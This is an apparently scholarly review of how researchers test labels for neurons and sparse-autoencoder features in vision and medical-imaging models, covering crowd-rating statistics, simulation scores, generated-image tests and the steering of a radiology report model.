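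### Whether raters err independently

Unanimous votes are strong evidence only if raters make their mistakes independently. If a look-alike that fools one worker also fools the other two, the second and third votes add no information, and the chance that the concept is present stays at 6% instead of rising to 75%.

The raters' agreement suggests that their errors don't fit this assumption. If each rater independently had a 23% chance of erring on every image, two raters would disagree 2 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 35% of the time. Chance disagreement on yes-or-no questions is at most 50%, so kappa couldn't exceed 1 − 0.35/0.5, or about 0.29. But *Beyond Top Activations* reports a kappa of 0.395 in the test on ten neurons, using Fleiss's version for more than two raters. Raters would agree more, as they did here, if some images misled many of them and others misled almost nobody.

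The team also tried a model in which the error rate varies between images and labels, following a Beta(0.75, 2.5) distribution chosen to fit the workers' answers. The average error rate is again 23%, but for about one image-label pair in eight, it is above 50%. In those cases, most raters give the wrong answer, so adding more raters makes a wrong verdict more likely. This model gave slightly less accurate correlations than the simple one. The team isn't sure why, but suggests that even nine ratings per image may be too few to estimate an error rate for each.

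In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), crowd workers looked at grids of images and decided whether each grid reflected meaning, visual properties, both or neither. Individual workers agreed with the majority on 65% of trials. When the majority chose "both", workers who disagreed chose meaning (44%) about as often as visual properties (42%). Their answers therefore varied because the images were ambiguous, rather than because of the random slips that the pooling formula assumes.

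The 23% error rate may also underestimate errors in the main study, because it comes from ImageNet classes that the team considered relatively unambiguous. Machine-written labels can be vague or even meaningless, such as "Undetermined Selectivity". Kappa fell to 0.27 for the labels of ResNet-50 and 0.19 for those of a vision transformer (ViT). Kappa also depends on how common the concepts are, so this drop doesn't translate directly into an error rate.

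Some of the disagreement comes from haste. The crowd workers earned $0.05 for judging 15 images, which the team expected to take 15 seconds. When three of the researchers rated images for the ten test neurons, their kappa was 0.77.

### Five labeling methods compared

The main study compared labels from five methods for 100 random neurons in each network. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are older methods that match neurons with existing concepts. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA are newer and use language models to write labels. MAIA is an agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron.

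The fifth method, Linear Explanations, comes from Oikarinen and Weng. For each image, SigLIP estimates how likely each concept on a long list is to be present. A regression then finds a few concepts whose weighted sum best predicts the neuron's activation over its whole range. One neuron's explanation begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". For the crowd study, the team limited each explanation to one concept to make the methods comparable.

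| Method | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, 5% prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

*Average correlation between the neuron's activations and the pooled ratings.*

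Linear Explanations scored highest in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods did worse because they focus on the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific, and because the labels vary more in quality. MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best label for one neuron, but other MAIA labels missed the concept entirely.

This doesn't show that language models are unsuited to the task, because the team ran MAIA with GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B, both much weaker than current models. Linear Explanations also had an advantage because its regression minimizes prediction error over all activations, which is close to what the correlation measures. The team acknowledges that crowd workers may also favor simple labels over complex ones. The study covered ordinary neurons, many of which are polysemantic, and the team expects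 language-model methods to do better on SAE features, whose strongest examples are more representative.

Another concern is the evaluation's heavy reliance on SigLIP. The team used it to choose the five methods from a longer list, select the images and supply one of the priors. Linear Explanations also uses a SigLIP model to find its labels. Oikarinen and Weng themselves recommend using different models to write and score explanations. Selecting images with SigLIP should cause little bias, since the weights correct for it, but a prior directly changes the answers.

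With SigLIP's prior, Linear Explanations scores higher than every other method by a statistically significant margin. With the 5% prior, it clearly beats INVERT and both language-model methods, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect could be due to chance (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for the ViT). On the ViT, SigLIP's prior more than doubled the scores of both Linear Explanations and MAIA. The higher scores could mean that the prior corrected the workers' mistakes or that it overrode their judgments.

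*Beyond Top Activations* also tests the labels without using the ratings. For each class in three other image datasets, it finds the ResNet-50 neuron whose label is closest to the class name and measures how well that neuron's activation identifies the class. Average AUROCs on the three datasets were 0.79, 0.75 and 0.73 with labels from Linear Explanations; 0.76, 0.73 and 0.73 with CLIP-Dissect; and 0.70, 0.72 and 0.69 with Describe-and-Dissect. The methods rank in the same order as in the crowd study, but the gap between the top two is small.

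All the crowd scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variance in a neuron's activation. The scores are low partly because of rating errors and partly because some neurons respond to more than one concept. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept can describe it well. By contrast, a neuron in the ViT that seems to respond only to mountain goats scored above 0.5.

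### Images that laypeople cannot read

The method needs raters who can recognize the concept. Workers were told to look up unfamiliar terms with an image search, which may be enough for "ground beetle" but not for a subtle sign of disease in a medical scan. If laypeople are wrong 40% of the time, it takes 12 unanimous "yes" votes to raise the probability of a concept from 1% to above 50%. If they are wrong half the time, their votes provide no information.

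Shared errors are worse, because pooling votes can make a wrong answer look certain. Suppose 60% of laypeople mistake a harmless shadow for a tumor. If 100 of them judge the image and 60 say "yes", the formula with a 23% error rate puts the probability of a tumor near 100%. Researchers therefore need to measure error rates on the same kind of images, with known answers, before they pool votes.

SigLIP may not recognize specialist concepts either. Guided sampling would still be valid, but rare concepts would require many more images. The team found that choosing images by the neuron's activation alone, without a vision-language model, also reduces the error considerably. SigLIP's prior is harder to replace. If SigLIP gives a real sign of disease a probability of 0.1%, even three correct "yes" votes, at an error rate of 23%, raise it to only 4%.

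For specialist labels, *Beyond Top Activations* suggests recruiting experts, who should make fewer errors but need more time. If an expert takes 30 seconds per image, judging 180 images for one label takes an hour and a half. Testing 1,000 labels would take 1,500 hours with only one expert per image.

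## Image features explained by machines and by people

A model that both writes and tests labels would save the cost of hiring raters, but researchers first need to know whether its scores agree with people's. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compared model and human scores on SAE features from vision networks. The study used ordinary photographs, including many of birds, so participants needed no special training.

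### Sixteen captions per image

The networks in the study (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) divide an image into small patches and produce a list of numbers for each. An SAE converts each list into activations for 12,288 features. Chiaburu and colleagues cut the image into a 4 by 4 grid and average a feature's activation within each cell. LLaVA 1.5, an open model that accepts images and text, then captions every cell, with instructions to describe only textures, shapes and colors.

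Gemma, one of Google's open language models, writes a one-sentence label for the feature without receiving the images. Its input is 80 captions from five strongly activating images, each with the feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemma then does the simulation test on 160 new captions, half from five other strongly activating images and half from five random ones.

As with audio, captions omit whatever the captioner doesn't put into words. Dividing the image into a grid loses more information because each cell is only 56 pixels wide. A cell might show part of a wing without the bird it belongs to. The network processes all the patches together, so its activations for that cell can depend on the rest of the bird.

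A label can also score well but leave something out. Gemma labeled one feature as responding to green vegetation, and the label scored 0.76. The examples included a patch of grass with an activation of 5 and a leaf with 6, but also a patch of cloudy sky with 6. The label "the background behind a bird" would cover all three, but the pipeline tests only the label Gemma generated.

### The user study

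Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and gave them two features of an SAE trained on DINOv2's activations for bird photographs. One seems to respond to branches and the other to water. For each feature, participants saw five images with the activation printed on every cell and wrote down what the feature seemed to detect. They then predicted the activations for ten new images, five of them random. The survey took 25 minutes on average, even though the researchers had made the task easier by using a scale from 0 to 2 and showing images instead of captions.

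The researchers excluded five people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. Most of the other 16 identified branches and water. The table shows how well Gemma's predictions and the remaining people's predictions correlated with the true activations.

| Feature | Gemma | Participants' average | Standard deviation among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
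| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The researchers also compared the scores image by image. In six of the 20 images, the true activation was zero in every cell, so the correlation is undefined. Gemma predicted all zeros for four of those six images, and seven participants did so for more than four. Over the other 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be very weak or very strong.

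### What "aligns with human judgment" can mean

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the machine's explanations align with human judgment. The most direct support is that most participants described the two features, branches and water, much as Gemma did. But both are easy to recognize and name, and both scored far above Gemma's average of 0.35 for this SAE (on the finer scale). People and Gemma might agree much less about a typical feature.

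The correlation of 0.62 shows only that Gemma tended to predict well on the same images as the participants did. An image with a clear waterline may be easy for anyone, so the scores could correlate even if Gemma and the participants used different labels. Both also did better on water than on branches, and that difference contributes to the correlation because images from the two features were pooled.

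Researchers mainly want a score that separates well-explained features from badly explained ones. Testing whether a score does this requires comparing many more than two features. With 60 features, a correlation of 0.62 would have an interval of 0.43 to 0.76. At the survey's pace, having 16 people work on each feature would take about 200 hours.

People can cover more features when the task is simpler. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied a model that processes both images and text. Their expert raters browsed examples from each tenth of a feature's activation range, from weakest to strongest, and either wrote an interpretation or called the feature uninterpretable. The raters didn't have to predict anything, so the study doesn't show whether their interpretations would hold on new images.

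### When the machine outscores its human check

Gemma's lead over the average participant was about one standard deviation on each feature, so some participants probably matched it. The study design also put people at a disadvantage. They had to make 320 predictions, which left less than five seconds for each. The table averages their individual scores. Averaging their predictions before scoring would have canceled some careless errors. On the other hand, excluding the people with the vaguest descriptions probably raised the human average.

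Participants also predicted activations from their own descriptions, so a low human score could come from a poor description or from poor predictions. Chiaburu and colleagues report that people found predicting much harder than describing. Nobody tested whether a person could predict activations from Gemma's label.

In a simulation test, the model stands in for a person reading the label. If the model predicts better than people do, people may not be able to use a label that scores well. Researchers who select labels by this score could choose descriptions that work better for models than for people.

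When participants perform worse than Gemma, researchers also can't assume that a participant who disagrees with it is right. The true activations show who predicted better, but not whether "water" is the right name for the feature. Some participants mentioned the background or the bird's surroundings for both features. On ten images, "water" and "a rippled background" could predict the activations about equally well.

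### Shuffled captions

To check that the score depends on the captions, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them among the patches and reran the pipeline. The average score over 100 features fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so Gemma was not relying on cues such as a cell's place in the list.

This control doesn't show that the captions are accurate, since a captioner that always mistakes reeds for grass would still produce captions that predict activations. It also doesn't test how specific the labels are. Shuffling labels among features, as Chen did for text, would show how much of the 0.35 another feature's label could achieve. That would be useful here because the most common words in Gemma's labels are generic.

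Larger versions of Gemma barely improved the average score, which was 0.33 with 4 billion parameters, 0.35 with 12 billion and 0.33 with 26 billion. The captions or the features, not the language model, probably limit the score.

### Metrics that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared seven measures of SAE quality across 27 combinations of network, image collection and SAE type. The measures included sparsity, how well the SAE rebuilds its input, and how similar its feature directions are. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below -0.6, and two of those correlations were the opposite of what theory predicts.

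Two of the measures are meant to capture interpretability itself, and they didn't agree with each other. One is the simulation score. The other is the *monosemanticity score*, which should be high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another:

MS = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, rescaled to between 0 and 1; sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, measured with another vision network; and n is the number of images. The table gives averages calculated from the published results.

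| SAE type | Features active per patch | Simulation score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 6,100 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK (keeps the strongest fifth) | about 2,400 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one by one) | about 100 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The formula explains some of the disagreement. It divides by the number of all image pairs, including those on which the feature is inactive. A feature fully active on 1% of images, all nearly identical, scores about 0.0001, while a feature fully active on every image scores 0.3 if the images have an average similarity of 0.3. The score therefore penalizes rarely active features, however consistent they are, and it was lowest for the sparsest SAE in all nine combinations of network and image collection.

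The standard SAEs are also unusual. They are hardly sparse, since about half of their features are active on each patch, replacing 384 or 768 numbers with roughly 6,100. For each model, the highest similarity between any two feature directions is the same to four decimal places across all three image collections, at 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both ViT and SigLIP. Random directions would give about 0.29 for DINOv2 and 0.21 for the other two. Training may have barely changed these directions, or the researchers may have measured them before training. The shuffled-caption control used this type of SAE. The SAE's labels may still be accurate, as labels for random networks can be.

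Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric can verify interpretability, and their results support at least that. But the correlations compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether two metrics would agree about which individual features are easy to interpret.

### Making images from the label

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different kind of test for vision networks, which uses the label to create new evidence. An image generator draws pictures of whatever the label names, and the test compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. *CoSy* reports the AUROC, with the generated pictures as positives and the photographs as negatives. This resembles the clarity score in FADE, which uses newly written passages.

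Kopf and colleagues first ran a control on 50 last-layer neurons with known classes in each of four image classifiers. The correct labels had average AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49.

The method is worse at detecting labels that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to all bodies of water but has the label "swimming pool". The generated pictures of pools activate it strongly, so the label scores well. The method doesn't generate a picture of a lake, which would show that the label is too narrow. Ratings of top images, by contrast, miss labels that are too broad.

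Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, adapted the test to check their own labeling method. SemanticLens embeds a neuron's top examples with a model similar to CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space, and picks the closest label from a fixed list. To test the result, Dreyer and colleagues generate 40 images for every label on the list. The response of neuron i to label k is its average activation over the set Cₖ of images made from that label:

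aᵢ(k) = (1/|Cₖ|) × Σ Mᵢ(x), summed over the images x in Cₖ

Mᵢ(x) is the neuron's activation on image x. The label's score places this response between the neuron's weakest and strongest responses to any label t on the list:

φ(i, k) = [aᵢ(k) − minₜ aᵢ(t)] / [maxₜ aᵢ(t) − minₜ aᵢ(t)]

The score is relative, so the label with the strongest response gets 1 even if every label on the list is wrong. It can also exaggerate tiny differences. If a neuron's responses to the labels range from 1.00 to 1.10, a label with a response of 1.05 gets 0.5.

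This seems to happen in the early layers of ResNet-50, where random labels scored 0.48 to 0.51 and SemanticLens labels only 0.51 to 0.58. In the last layer tested, random labels scored 0.06 to 0.13 and SemanticLens labels 0.45 to 0.75. So a score of 0.55 is good evidence for a label in the last layer tested but almost no evidence for one in the early layers.

### Labels written to please the generator

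*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to write labels as well as to test them. A small Llama model proposes a label, the image generator SDXL produces five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on those images is the label's score. Llama then proposes another label based on the scores so far. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, the method keeps the highest-scoring label.

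For one neuron, the best starting labels were "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72). Llama proposed "flat surface", which scored only 0.11, and then "weightlifting", which got the highest score, 1.46. The broader summary "table-based exercise" scored 0.66. The winning label may describe only one of the things the neuron responds to, because the search narrowed to weightlifting without examining why pool tables activated the neuron.

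A search like this can also find labels that suit the generator's style. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested for this by replacing SDXL with another generator, FLUX, during labeling but not scoring. They also ran a test on real photographs, correlating a neuron's activations with SigLIP's estimate of how well each photograph matches the label.

| Labeling method | AUROC on generated images | Correlation on real images |
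|---|---|---|
| LINE with SDXL | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| LINE's starting labels only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

*Averages over six networks. A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on two of them.*

Using the same generator for labeling and scoring helped only slightly, and LINE beat the older methods either way. The repeated search raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 but barely changed the correlation, so it mostly produced a stronger response to generated pictures rather than a better account of the neuron's behavior on real ones. The correlations are all very low, although SigLIP's own mistakes may be partly responsible.

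### Changing one thing in a picture

Two images that differ only in the labeled property would separate water from the scenery that usually surrounds it, which neither whole generated pictures nor real photographs do. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built collections of such pairs. They match SAE features to concepts that people have annotated, then check whether the features respond when only that concept changes. Making the SAE much larger could weaken this response.

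Zaigrajew and colleagues ran a similar test, using an image editor to remove the labeled object from real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation almost to zero. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, so a person had to inspect the results.

### Images that generators cannot draw

That inspection is easy for images of volcanoes but hard for medical scans. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that their method may not work for medical and satellite images, because both the generator and the language model have to understand the concept.

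Suppose a feature responds to a faint sign of disease and has the correct label. If the generator draws a healthy scan whatever the prompt, the feature stays inactive and the label gets a low score. A wrong label can also get a high score if, for example, the generator makes all its pictures of a disease slightly too dark, because a feature that responds to darkness will then appear to detect the disease.

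Only someone who can read the scans would notice either fault. Kopf and colleagues checked their generator by comparing neurons' responses to real and generated images of the same everyday objects, and the responses largely overlapped. The same check on scans would require real examples that experts had already annotated, and researchers could use those to test the label directly, without the generator.

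*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) describes a test that doesn't require generating images. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, writes a label from a feature's images and from metadata such as scan type and body part. In a separate call, the model ranks five candidate labels, and the score is the rank of the correct one. Guessing would give an average rank of 3. Because MedGemma both writes and ranks the labels, the test is circular in the same way as Gemini's scores for CosyVoice3.

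## Chest X-ray features labeled by a model that saw only text

A labeler that misreads medical images might produce better labels without them. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label the features of MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of a radiology report from chest X-rays. They gave GPT-4o only text because earlier studies had cast doubt on how well the GPT-4 models understood X-rays.

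### What GPT-4o received

MAIRA-2 turns each X-ray into 1,369 image tokens and places them among text tokens, which may include the reason for the examination and the report on an earlier X-ray. A language model with 7 billion parameters then writes the findings. Bouzid and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from the middle of this language model. They ran the model on past examinations together with the radiologists' findings, so a feature could be active on the image, the prompt or the findings.

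The examinations came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. For each feature, GPT-4o received 50 examples, half with the feature strongly active and half with it inactive. Each example contained the text up to a token marked with double square brackets, and the next 100 characters. A short placeholder replaced every X-ray. GPT-4o then took the detection test on examples from other patients, usually 100 activating and 100 inactive.

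The researchers kept only the last of each X-ray's 1,369 tokens, because the model has not yet processed the whole image at the earlier ones. A feature that responds to one part of the lung might be active only on the tokens they removed.

### What the label can claim

One feature is labeled "Cardiomegaly or enlarged cardiac silhouette" (an enlarged heart) and has an F1 of 0.86. This score is good evidence that the feature tends to be active where the text discusses a large heart. But it doesn't show whether the feature responds to those words or to the heart in the X-ray, because the words and an enlarged heart usually occur together.

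| X-ray shows a large heart | Report mentions one | If the feature responds to words | If the feature responds to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Active | Active |
| No | No | Inactive | Inactive |
| Yes | No | Inactive | Active |
| No | Yes | Active | Inactive |

Only the cases in the last two rows can distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could create such cases by keeping the report and swapping the X-ray, but Bouzid and colleagues don't report this test.

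A labeler that receives only the report text can also mistake a phrase that often accompanies a visual finding for what the feature detects. Suppose a feature responds to a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Radiologists often telephone the patient's doctor about this finding and record the call in the report. The labeler might then label the feature as "telephone calls".

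Reports are also an incomplete guide to the images. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels that annotators derived from MIMIC-CXR images with labels derived from the matching reports. Agreement was low for all four conditions studied, with kappas of 0.06, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.35 when the report labels came from the concluding section. Some of this disagreement arises because X-rays are hard to read, and the annotators often disagreed with each other about the images too.

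The limits of text are clearest for two features labeled "Presence of double-bracketed image tags" and "Prominent images marked by double brackets in descriptions", with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.88. The labeling pipeline added the brackets, so MAIRA-2 never processed them. The labels correctly place the features on image tokens but don't describe what the images show.

Both features may be active on almost every X-ray. The study's averages imply about two images and 220 retained tokens per examination, so roughly 5,000 of the 500,000 sampled tokens should be image tokens. The two features were active on 5,185 and 5,661 tokens. Their activations could still vary with what the X-ray shows, such as rising with the amount of fluid around the lungs. The detection test wouldn't reveal this, because nearly all its inactive examples are text.

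Bouzid and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o the findings section as a description of the X-ray. Surprisingly, this did not increase the number of interpretable features. They point out that many examples already included part of the findings. That can't explain the result for image tokens, which come before the findings. For those, the report may not mention what the feature responds to.

### How many labels worked

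GPT-4o wrote labels for 16,299 features. Only 288 of them (1.8% of the SAE's features) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which Bouzid and colleagues describe as random performance. On a balanced test, a scorer that guesses at random gets an F1 of about 0.5, and one that always answers yes gets 0.67. Many of the features between 0.5 and 0.75 may therefore also do no better than a scorer that ignores the label. The study doesn't report how many features score above 0.67.

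A label that scores below 0.67 can still be useful, however. If a label fits half the activating examples and a tenth of the inactive ones, its F1 is 0.63 but its balanced accuracy is 0.70. Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision, so most labels were too broad, and narrow ones like this are probably uncommon.

The baseline is also lower for rare features, which didn't always have 100 activating examples. One feature labeled "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (one side of the diaphragm sits too high) scored 0.97. It was active on only 159 of the 500,000 sampled tokens, and about half of those were available for scoring. The label is probably good, but its score is based on few examples.

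Some published scores differ between the main text and the appendix, such as 0.93 and 0.88 for a feature that responds to the word "however". The researchers accidentally reversed the order of the SAE's nested groups of features during training, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable.

Low-scoring labels were often generic. Seventeen features share the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", with an F1 of 0.50. Another six share "Comparison of current imaging findings to prior studies", with an F1 of 0.40. Radiologists constantly compare new X-rays with old ones, so these labels fit much of the text. They describe what is common in the data, as did the label "a man is speaking" for the audio feature that responded to "ba".

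Even among the 61 features that scored above 0.85, Bouzid and colleagues found seven apparent repeats, including a second "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm". These features may differ in ways that appear only in the X-rays, or the SAE may have split one concept into several features. It's impossible to tell which from the text alone.

Some of the best labels are about wording, such as the use of "however" or "possible". Text is all the evidence these labels need.

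### Steering the reports

Bouzid and colleagues then steered 67 features to see whether MAIRA-2's reports would change as the labels suggested. They chose mainly high-scoring features and added others that were often active, because these seemed easier to steer in early tests. The results are therefore close to a best case.

They multiplied each feature's direction by 10 and added the result to the activations at every token while MAIRA-2 wrote reports on 7,906 examinations. GPT-4o compared each new report with the original. It rated, from 0 to 1, the changes that matched the feature's label (on-target) and those that didn't (off-target). Any rating above 0.1 counted as a change.

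| What the label describes | F1 | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | 0.87 | Only on-target changes in 11.3% of reports, the highest share for any feature |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.84 | Both kinds of change in 27.4% of reports |
| Telephone notification | 0.86 | Off-target changes in over half of reports, almost no on-target ones |
| Scoliosis (a curved spine) | 0.90 | Off-target changes in over half of reports, almost no on-target ones |

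In about 35% of cases across all features, nothing changed.

The full label of the third feature is "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery." In one example, the original report described a small amount of fluid on the right side and no pneumothorax. Steering added a pneumothorax on the right, fluid on the left and "tips in the esophagus" to the report, but it did not add a telephone call. In an example for scoliosis, the new report mentioned wires from chest surgery and lymph nodes linked to sarcoidosis, a different disease, but did not mention the spine.

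A report can get a perfect on-target score and still be inaccurate. One original report described a new shadow on the lung that might be pneumonia. After steering with the "clear lungs" feature, the report stated that the lungs were clear. GPT-4o gave this the best possible ratings, 1 for on-target and 0 for off-target changes, because it checked the text against the label, not the X-ray.

One purpose of steering was to stop MAIRA-2 from inventing notes about contact with doctors. A developer who trusted the label and suppressed the telephone feature for this purpose could end up changing the medical findings instead. Features with large off-target effects when strengthened tended to have them when suppressed too, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

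### Is the label, the feature or the steering at fault?

The telephone label may be incomplete. If the feature represents urgent findings, GPT-4o may have labeled only the phrase that often accompanies them. Under a better label, such as "findings that need immediate attention", adding a pneumothorax would be an on-target change. A misplaced tube would also fit this label, but a small amount of fluid probably would not.

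The feature itself may also mix several concepts, or it may detect words about telephone calls without making the model produce them. Bouzid and colleagues removed features that clearly described only the input, but they used the labels to identify those features.

The steering method is another likely cause. The telephone feature is normally active on 0.2% of tokens, but steering added its direction to all of them, including the image tokens. If that direction has a length of 1, as is usual in SAEs, the added vector was also almost half the average length of MAIRA-2's activation vectors at this layer (22.3). A change this large could alter the findings whatever the feature represents.

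The steering method can't be the whole explanation, since the same steering strength worked better for other features. Among 50 high-scoring features, those active more often tended to have larger on-target effects, with a rank correlation of 0.40. Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the model represents common concepts better. Alternatively, steering at every token may be less disruptive when the feature is normally active on many tokens.

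Bouzid and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. Another way to test the method would be to steer only on tokens where the feature is normally active. The label would be right if telephone calls then appeared in the reports, but it would need to change if urgent findings kept appearing without calls.

The scoring also makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. If a report already describes fluid on both sides, strengthening the fluid feature can produce little further on-target change. And if the original report contained only a phrase such as "no significant interval change", a more detailed new report could count as off-target.

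### Features of a network that receives only images

If a network receives only images, no one can mislabel a response to words as a response to a scan. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE for such a network, Merlin, which processes abdominal CT scans, and another for a text model that processes the matching radiology reports.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled features of both networks using only the reports. It received reports for 20 patients whose data strongly activated a feature and 20 whose data didn't. To test the label, it sorted 40 other patients' reports, knowing that half belonged in each group. Holland and colleagues called a feature interpretable if Gemini sorted at least 75% of these reports correctly, which would happen by chance about once in 500 attempts.

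By this standard, 88.6% of the report features were interpretable, compared with only 52.5% of the image features. The researchers tested only features associated with later disease, so the figures don't apply to all features. Some of the gap probably comes from findings in the images that the reports don't mention, but image features may also be less coherent than text features.

For example, Gemini couldn't reliably label feature I76 from reports, although the feature was associated with later infections and sepsis. When radiologists looked at the scans, they found severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. A pipeline that used only text would have discarded this feature as uninterpretable.

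Inspecting the scans didn't always make clear what a feature represented. Another image feature, I87, was associated with 96 of the 141 later diseases studied. The researchers looked at scans and masked parts of them to see what reduced the feature's activation. This pointed to the liver, the spleen and nearby veins, but they still describe the feature only as an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern". They also don't report how well the radiologists agreed on what I76 and I87 show.

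### Labels judged by another language model

Other researchers now give medical images to the labeler directly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives an AI agent the five X-rays that most strongly activate a feature, with the active areas highlighted. The agent looks for features that let a classifier rely on a shortcut. Every patient with a pneumothorax in the training data also had a chest drain, so the classifier could learn to detect the drain instead. The highlighting can show whether a feature is active on the drain or on the lung, which a written report can't. But the prompt also describes the suspected shortcut, which may encourage the agent to find it.

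In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, MedGemma wrote and judged labels for 200 features of CT and MRI images, 100 from each of two networks. It ranked the true label first among five candidates for 83 features of DINOv3, a general-purpose network, and 70 features of BiomedParse, a medical network. Guessing would give about 20 for each network.

These results look far better than MAIRA-2's 1.8%, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The 100 features were selected from several thousand because their strongest images had the most consistent organs, whereas Bouzid and colleagues scored almost every feature. The MedGemma judge also received the same five images the labeler had used, so the test doesn't show whether a label would fit new images.

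The wrong candidates were labels of randomly chosen features. If the true label mentions a CT scan of the abdomen and the others mention MRI scans or different organs, the judge needs little medical skill to pick the true one. The scans also included none from diseased patients, so the test doesn't show whether MedGemma can label signs of disease. The study calls for evaluation by experts.

A language model can be a good judge when it has a reliable text to compare with. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) generated explanations of how classifiers distinguish types of tumor in tissue images. A language model scored these explanations against reference descriptions that pathologists had curated. Its scores correlated at 0.87 with a pathologist's review of some of the explanations.

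This supports using a model to compare two texts, but not using one to judge a label from images. The references were essential, because one method's explanations scored 0.11 on average, hardly better than the 0.09 for explanations built from random concepts. Both kinds use medical vocabulary, so a reader who doesn't know the correct answer might accept either.

### Names and checks from clinicians

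Clinicians' annotations can also replace the labeler. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) used images of prostate tissue on which pathologists, three per sample, had outlined growth patterns that help determine how aggressive a cancer is. The researchers trained an SAE further so that small sets of features would predict how many of the three pathologists had marked each spot. This named 69 of the 2,048 features.

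The names still fit the features on new data. In biopsies from another hospital, the features for cribriform (sieve-like) glands detected them with an AUROC of 0.849. For the most aggressive growth pattern, AUROCs ranged from 0.846 to 0.919 when up to six pathologists provided the reference annotations.

Zafeiriou and colleagues also removed the named features before a grading network used them, and predictions of the corresponding pattern fell by 49% to 98%. They repeated the test with 20 random sets of equally active unnamed features, and each removal of named features had a larger effect than removing any of the 20 random sets. A similar comparison would have made MAIRA-2's steering results much easier to interpret.

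However, the training shaped these features to fit the names, so the study doesn't show whether a labeler can correctly name features that an SAE finds by itself. The AUROCs also apply to sums of several features, up to 24 for cribriform glands. The other 1,979 features remain unnamed.

If clinicians checked the labels directly, they would disagree about some of them. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists read 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. All five saw it in 32 X-rays and ruled it out in 200, but they disagreed on the other 268. One radiologist might therefore reject the label "atelectasis" for a feature because an X-ray seems normal, while another might accept it.

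Existing dataset labels aren't a safe substitute. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and another public collection. Each agreed with fewer than 60% of the published labels.

Labels from language models need checking too. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists reviewed a language model's suggested labels for 1,000 X-rays. In 61.9% of cases, most radiologists did not fully agree with the suggestions, though this includes cases in which they mostly agreed. Individual radiologists' kappa with the majority verdict was 0.62, but kappas were above 0.7 for nine specific findings.

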